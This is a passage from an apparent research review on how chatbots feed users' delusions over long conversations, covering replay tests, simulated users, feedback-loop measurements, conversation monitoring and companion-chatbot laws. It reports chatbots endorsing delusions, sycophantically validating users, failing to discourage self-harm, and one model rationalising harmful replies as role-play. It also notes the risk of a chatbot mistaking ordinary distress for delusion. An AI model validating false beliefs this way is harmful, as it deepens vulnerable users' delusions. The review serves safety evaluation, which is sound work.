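The test had only 14 conversations for each version, and the two graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 for particular behaviours. The largest differences are probably real, but smaller ones, such as the gap between the two versions of GPT-5, may not be. Kirgis and colleagues also used temporary chats, so the test left out memory.

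### Newer models in old conversations

Most of the models in these studies are now more than a year old. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *DelusionEval*, using conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals, drawn from the chat logs described earlier. They showed a model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and scored its reply. They then discarded that reply and continued to the user's next message, keeping the original chatbot's reply in the conversation. The user messages are real, but they respond to the original chatbot rather than the model being tested.

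The original chatbots had shown behaviours linked to delusions, such as endorsing them, at a rate of 86.2% in the selected passages. The rate was 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 70.0% for a version of Grok 4.20. Newer and larger models were not consistently better.

GPT-4o scored only 50.3%, although it had written most of the original replies. Moore and colleagues had chosen these passages because they were harmful, so a second attempt would probably be milder. They add that the original chatbots may have had instructions and memories that the test lacked.

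Longer conversations made some behaviours worse. When the researchers included 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four points, even after the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. A test that starts from an empty context may therefore miss part of the problem. The replay shows how well a newer model can recover from another chatbot's mistakes, but the newer model might never have let the conversation reach that point.

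The most recent models do better at other kinds of safety. In DailySafe, GPT-6 Sol passed 92% of the tasks, compared with 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 83%, compared with 71% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. But these gains are weak evidence of progress on delusional spirals, because noticing that a cutting board is dirty is quite different from disagreeing with someone who wants to be believed.

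### Whether simulated users resemble people

The doctors in SIM-VAIL also rated how realistic the simulated user's messages were, giving an average of 4.15 out of 5 and calling only 1% clearly artificial. But even when the messages are believable, the conversation can develop in a way that no real one would. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user finally agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and arriving at a hospital. The user kept chatting throughout, and GPT-5 responded as though this were normal.

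*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight, with the same AI agent. The researchers combined several measures of resemblance into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

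The simulators were too polite and too helpful, which created what Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode" for the agent. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with only 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain ("This is ridiculous"), while many simulators calmly tried another approach. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with the simulators.

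More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Telling one simulator about these differences made some of its habits more human but others less so, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in more varied conversations. They took 1,000 real conversations with chatbots, on subjects from travel to mental health, and had seven kinds of simulated user attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while one simulated user, a version of GPT-5.2, averaged 2,102. The simulated users also generally gave more praise and revealed more about themselves than real users did. The most realistic was a model trained on real users' messages, but it had an advantage because some of the test conversations came from the same collection as its training data.

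Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging results in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which people solved maths problems or wrote documents with an AI assistant, and checked whether simulated users led to similar ratings of the assistants. When the simulators had basic instructions, the ratings correlated with people's at 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for writing. When each simulator also had a detailed profile of a real user, covering, for example, knowledge and message length, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

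Dou and colleagues took each profile from the conversation the simulator was meant to reproduce. This works for comparing assistants on tasks people have already done. Profiling someone like Brooks before his conversation would be harder, and his profile after three weeks would have been very different from his profile on the first day.

None of these studies looked at delusions, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to open-ended social conversations. A cooperative simulated customer makes an agent look better than it is, but safety tests may have the opposite error. SIM-VAIL's users were trying to make the chatbot fail, which may have made it look worse than it is. In *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) made simulated customers more difficult without changing what they wanted. This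 lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score for succeeding consistently over four attempts by up to 62%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by up to 69%.

### Why errors grow in a loop

In a test of single replies, an unrealistic message causes a limited error. In the two-variable model, a message that expresses a belief 20% too strongly makes the chatbot's endorsement 20% too strong. In a conversation, the chatbot's reply affects the simulator's next message, which affects the next reply, so an error in how the simulator reacts recurs and grows every turn.

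The table shows what would happen if researchers tried to simulate user B, who has *b* = 0.45, but the simulator gave the wrong weight to what the chatbot wrote. The chatbot is the mirroring one, with *d* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.4.

| Simulator's *b* | Chatbot's first reply | Growth factor per turn | User's endorsement after 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 (20% too high) | 0.4 | 1.14 | 8.7 |
| 0.45 (correct) | 0.4 | 1.10 | 4.5 |
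| 0.36 (20% too low) | 0.4 | 1.06 | 2.1 |
| 0.225 (half) | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

The first reply is the same in every row. After 20 turns, a 20% error in either direction changes the result by a factor of about two. If the simulator gives the chatbot half the correct weight, the belief fades, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that this chatbot is safe for B. Running more conversations wouldn't help, because the error is the same in all of them.

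Using the same simulator for every chatbot doesn't solve the problem either. A simulator that behaves like user C can rank two chatbots in the wrong order for people like user D.

A simulated user that endorses a belief at a constant level of 1, whatever the chatbot writes, is unrealistic but still useful for measuring the chatbot's side of the safety limit derived earlier, *e*/(1−*d*). SIM-VAIL's users are probably close to this because they are instructed to keep pressing.

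The user's side of the limit, (1−*a*)/*b*, has to be measured in people. Paech's simulated user is suggestible because it was instructed to be, so its behaviour is no evidence of how suggestible real users are. The three comparisons with people don't provide this number either, because they measured how people write, what they ask for and how they rate an assistant, but not how much a reply changes what they believe.

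## Measuring and limiting harm in the pair

Evaluating the pair requires measuring both the chatbot and the user. Researchers can measure the chatbot without putting anyone at risk, but measuring the user takes longer and raises ethical problems.

### Five measurements

Mirroring is the easiest to measure. A researcher writes two versions of a user message that differ only in how firmly they endorse a false belief, and people who don't know the purpose of the test rate how firm each one is. The chatbot answers each version many times, because single replies vary by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raising the user's endorsement from 0.2 to 0.7 raises the chatbot's from 0.05 to 0.20. Dividing the chatbot's change of 0.15 by the user's change of 0.5 gives an *e* of 0.3. The researcher should repeat the test with true beliefs, since a chatbot that had become less agreeable about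 everything would also have a low *e*.

To find out how long a disturbance lasts, the researcher continues both versions of the conversation with the same neutral user messages. If the gap between the chatbot's replies shrinks from 0.15 to 0.09 and then to 0.054, 60% of it remains after each turn, so *d* is 0.6. The original user message is still in the context, so this figure may include some of its influence. If the user holds steady at 1, the chatbot's endorsement would settle at 0.3/(1−0.6) = 0.75.

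Recovery needs its own test, because a large error may not fade the way a small one does. Mehta and colleagues recommend such a test and argue that some harmful replies are inevitable when chatbots send billions of messages a week. The researcher samples replies until the chatbot produces a bad one, leaves it in the conversation, and has the user respond with mild doubt. In the example, the chatbot withdraws its claim within three replies in 55 of 100 attempts.

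The score should count only explicit corrections, because a chatbot can avoid endorsing harmful ideas without opposing them. When Moore and colleagues replayed real conversations, the small model Qwen3.5-9B showed delusional behaviour about 13% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5.4. But it discouraged self-harm and violence only 5% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4.

Researchers should measure the user's belief outside the chat, because people write things they don't believe when they role-play and may keep their doubts to themselves. Participants can rate their confidence in a private questionnaire before the conversations, straight afterwards and some weeks later. If researchers randomly vary how strongly the chatbot endorses a harmless belief, they can estimate *b* from the difference between the groups and *a* from the participants whose chatbot stays neutral. In the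 two-variable model, *h* describes messages, so researchers would also have to establish how messages relate to the ratings.

Combining the measurements of the human and the chatbot gives the share of a specified population whose conversations escalate. Suppose the population is adults who use this chatbot every week, and the measurements divide them into four groups.

| Share of users | *a* | *b* | Loop gain | Factor per turn | Factor per turn if *e* falls to 0.2 |
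|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 9% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 0.9% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.75 | 1.17 | 1.10 |

Conversations escalate for the bottom two groups, or 1% of users. Reducing *e* to 0.2 cuts this share to 0.1%. Reducing *d* from 0.6 to 0.4 would do the same, because either change lowers the chatbot's settling level from 0.75 to 0.5.

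A ten-turn test would miss the 0.9% group and record a fading belief, because the group's endorsement falls at first and takes 15 turns to pass its starting point. The result for this group also depends on estimating *b* accurately. If the true value were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the loop gain would be exactly 1 and the belief would no longer grow. The evaluation should therefore report a range, here 0.1–1%, and the length of the conversations it tested.

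### Sources of evidence

No single source can supply all of these measurements.

| Source | Real person | Person reacts to the tested chatbot | Belief measured outside the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed conversations | Yes | No | No |
| Simulators trained on real logs | No | Only in simulation | No |
| Consenting users followed for weeks | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Monitoring of deployed chats | Yes | Yes | No |

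Replays are a good way to measure mirroring because they use the messages of people who came to harm. They test recovery less directly because the bad replies in the context came from another chatbot. Replays can also show why a model fails to recover. Moore and colleagues found that a large Qwen model often justified harmful replies in its written reasoning by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play. In one case it reasoned that it "shouldn't claim I am actually sentient in a scientific sense" but was alive within the story.

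Mehta and colleagues suggest training simulated users on real delusional conversations. But their own logs mostly involve GPT-4o, which rarely disagreed, so a simulator trained on them would have few examples of how delusional users react to disagreement. Those examples are the most important ones for testing a safer chatbot.

*SimAI* (2026) builds simulated patients from an explicit theory instead. Each patient has a network of thoughts, emotions, behaviours and bodily sensations that trigger or reinforce one another, and different parts become active as the conversation proceeds. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed the patients and rated them more authentic than patients built with the comparison methods. In principle, researchers could adjust the connections to match measurements from people. Weilnhammer and colleagues caution that their own simulated users are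 not "empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients".

### Monitoring real conversations

Ordinary studies include too few people from rare groups of users, such as the 0.1% in the example. But companies can look for these users among millions of conversations, if they can protect people's privacy.

*Clio* (2024) introduced Anthropic's tool for this, which uses language models to classify conversations and summarise groups of similar ones, so analysts can read the summaries instead of the chats. *Who's in Charge?* applied it to 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on four-level scales from none to severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard when there are only four levels.

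Most conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's view of reality escalated. Users asked for validation, received it, built on it, and rarely tested their ideas against reality. The chatbot mainly validated what users already believed and seldom invented false information.

The selection of severe conversations probably doesn't fully explain why they got worse along the way. A conversation chosen because it became severe will usually have worsened, but the researchers chose conversations in the same way when users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot, and most of those stayed stable. The result is therefore some evidence that feedback loops also occur outside the support groups that supplied the chat logs, though it is rough because the researchers took the patterns from summaries of groups of conversations.

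User ratings would be a poor way to detect harm, because conversations in which people appeared to have adopted a false belief received more approval than average. Approval was lower than average when people had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, often because they already regretted doing so.

The method examines each conversation separately, so it can't track how a person's belief grows over several weeks. Linking a user's conversations would help but would expose more about that person. Mehta and colleagues point out that their statistical model needs only a yes-or-no label for each message, so a company could estimate influence over time without giving analysts the text. They also warn that similar methods could be used to profile or exploit vulnerable people.

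### The ethical limit

Researchers may not induce a delusion in someone to test a theory, even with consent, because a delusion can take away the judgement the person needs to withdraw. This rules out the most direct way of measuring *b* in the people who matter most.

Researchers can still run experiments in which the expected change is harmless or beneficial, like the number-rule experiment, and correct any false beliefs afterwards. When a company introduces a new safeguard in stages, it can choose at random who gets it first, as long as nobody receives a version worse than the existing one. A later difference in beliefs between users with and without the safeguard would show what it had changed. Researchers can also follow people who already use chatbots, without changing what the chatbot says. However, studies that exclude people with serious mental illness provide little evidence about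 them.

### Two weeks with role-play companions

In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied people who use companion chatbots that play a fixed character, such as a villain or a romantic partner. They first interviewed 16 users, who often chose a character to suit their mood. One felt comforted during a chat but bad afterwards, because they realised they would rather talk to the character than to people.

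The researchers then built their own platform, with characters modelled on 500 popular ones from Character.ai and running on GPT-4.1. For a week, 102 people in Australia who already used such companions spent about ten minutes a day on it and reported their mood three times a day by choosing an emoji. They then stopped using it for a week. They completed a depression questionnaire at the start and after each week. The researchers excluded anyone with a serious mental health condition or in psychiatric treatment and had a clinical psychologist on the team, and no crises occurred.

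Mood usually improved during a day's session. Deng and colleagues conclude that this relief can mask a longer-term decline, mainly because depression scores rose again after the week of use in a group of ten people with mild distress. But the statistic they report for this rise (*Z* = 1.05) corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.29, not the published 0.040, so the rise could easily be chance. Scores in both this group and the most distressed group were significantly lower after two weeks than at the start. These drops aren't good evidence that companions help, since the study had no control group and people grouped partly by their high scores tend to score lower the next time.

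They also report that the mood of 12 people with high anxiety declined between the first and sixth days. With four groups and a choice of start and end days, there were 24 tests that could have reached significance. Chance alone would produce about one significant result on average. Two tests reached significance, and they covered nearly the same days.

The conversation logs may be more useful for evaluation. Automatic filters flagged 24% of exchanges in the healthiest group and 6–11% in the other three. Most of these exchanges involved violence or harassment, often as part of a story. A company that looked for vulnerable users by counting flagged messages would therefore have been led to the healthiest group instead. Deng and colleagues recommend tracking when flagged content begins and how long it lasts, because the timing was less regular in the vulnerable groups. However, those groups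 had 10–23 members and the healthiest group had 57, so their averages would vary more anyway.

The study measured mood and depression, not false beliefs, so it provides little evidence about delusional spirals. It does show that researchers can follow willing users, record both sides of their conversations and test the users outside the chat. But the study's ten minutes a day for a week add up to just over an hour, far less than the 300 hours Brooks spent with ChatGPT.

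### Breaking the loop

A break temporarily stops the chatbot's influence. In the two-variable model, user B's endorsement fades during a break but grows at the same rate as before once the conversation resumes. User C's endorsement keeps growing even during the break. A real break may help more than it does in the model if the person sleeps or talks to a friend, since either could lower *a*.

California requires operators of companion chatbots to remind minors at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human and should take a break, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. A similar rule for adults would have given Brooks up to 100 reminders. But he had asked for reality checks more than 50 times and carried on, so reminders alone probably would not have stopped him. Deng and colleagues also cite a warning that repeated reminders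 of this kind may create risks.

A new chat doesn't reset the user's belief, so its effect depends heavily on how often the user starts one. If B opens a new chat with the mirroring chatbot every four turns, B's endorsement falls by about 2% over those turns, but if B does so every five turns, it rises by 7%. A single new chat after weeks of conversation therefore only delays the growth in endorsement.

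De-escalation works better early. Suppose one well-judged reply lowers B's endorsement by 0.5. If it comes at turn 5, B's endorsement is 1.4 lower at turn 20 than it would have been, compared with only 0.4 lower if it comes at turn 19. But the problem is hard to recognise at turn 5, when B's messages have barely changed.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) offers a way to test this. Its simulated users become more distressed over 16 turns, and some also have a delusion. One version of the chatbot follows fixed safety instructions, while another assesses whether the user holds delusional beliefs before replying. It is important to include users who are distressed but not delusional, because a chatbot that mistook ordinary distress for delusion could alienate people who needed support.

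Referring the user to other people brings in evidence that doesn't depend on what the user told the chatbot. It may also give the user a reason to rely on the chatbot less, which would lower *b*. Evaluators should check whether the user spoke to someone, since a chatbot can recommend a friend or therapist in every reply without any effect. The other person also needs to be able to disagree, because a friend may come to share the user's belief, as Brooks's best friend did.

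### A planner for long relationships

A chatbot could also consider the rest of the relationship when choosing each reply. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) presents a planner that does this to prevent emotional dependence. The paper divides a relationship into five stages, from using the chatbot as a tool to replacing human relationships with it, and treats only the final stage as harmful.

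The planner can't observe the stage, so it estimates the probability of each stage from cues in the user's messages, such as whether the user attributes feelings to the chatbot, and updates these probabilities every turn. It then chooses one of five types of reply, ranging from reinforcing companionship to directing the user towards other people, and a language model writes the reply.

A type of reply is allowed only if at least one plan that begins with it satisfies

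min over θ of *P*(no harmful stage in the next *L* turns | θ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Each θ is a possible model of how this user responds, and the bound must hold even for the least favourable one. The tests used three such models, with *L* set to 8 and δ between 0.02 and 0.2. With δ = 0.05, a reply is allowed only if the planner can find a way to keep the risk over the next eight turns at 5% or less. Among the allowed replies, the planner picks the one that leaves open the most continuations that are both safe and useful. Looking seven turns ahead means considering up to 78,125 plans, so a neural network learns in advance to estimate which first reply is best.

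The bound is weaker than it may seem, because the planner makes a new plan after each reply. It could in principle use the full 5% allowance at every turn, which would add up to a 79% risk over 30 turns. One comparison method, which met the same bound with δ = 0.2 but always chose the most useful allowed reply, reached the harmful stage in 32% of 30-turn conversations.

To check plans quickly, Picano and Niyato also assume that one type of reply is the most protective at every stage and for every possible user model. This assumption would fail for a population that included both C and D, since the reply that calms one makes the other worse. They further assume that a later stage never makes further escalation less likely.

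They tested the planner in 600 simulated conversations for each setting. With δ = 0.05 and the planner looking two turns ahead, 2.7% of conversations reached the harmful stage, compared with 68% under a policy meant to resemble current chatbots. But a simple filter that judged only the latest message matched that 2.7% rate and was almost as useful by the researchers' own scores. Planning helped more when the most protective reply had less effect on users. In that setting, 0.2% of conversations reached the harmful stage when the planner looked seven turns ahead, compared with 9.0% under a filter that used the conversation's history. The two were almost equally useful.

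No real users took part. The only real data were 177 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers used these messages to check how well language models could detect the cues, with other language models supplying the correct answers.

Some of the simulation's numbers are also poorly supported. It assumes that a reply reinforcing companionship makes escalation 7.4 times more likely than a neutral one, a figure Picano and Niyato attribute to Moore and colleagues. That figure seems to be how much more likely a chatbot was to express romantic interest after the user had done so, which would make it a measure of the user's influence on the chatbot rather than the reverse. The planner kept harm low even though it misjudged the stage in 44% of turns, but the simulated users followed the same kind of model that the planner assumes. Picano and Niyato acknowledge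 that the method still needs testing on data from real relationships.

### What companies must report

California's companion chatbot law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm ZwillGen thinks it probably covers most general-purpose chatbots, because it applies to any that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. From July 2027, operators must file annual reports. These cover crisis referrals and the company's procedures for suicide and self-harm, according to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. New York's law applies to users of all ages but requires no annual report, according to Morrison Foerster. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* lists further bills in California and a Connecticut law that takes effect on 1 October 2026.

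The reporting duties, as these firms describe them, don't cover how a chatbot's behaviour changes over a long conversation. A count of crisis referrals is also hard to interpret, because it rises if the chatbot gets better at recognising a crisis or if more users have one. A company could meet the Californian requirement without finding out whether its chatbot had helped cause the crises it reported.
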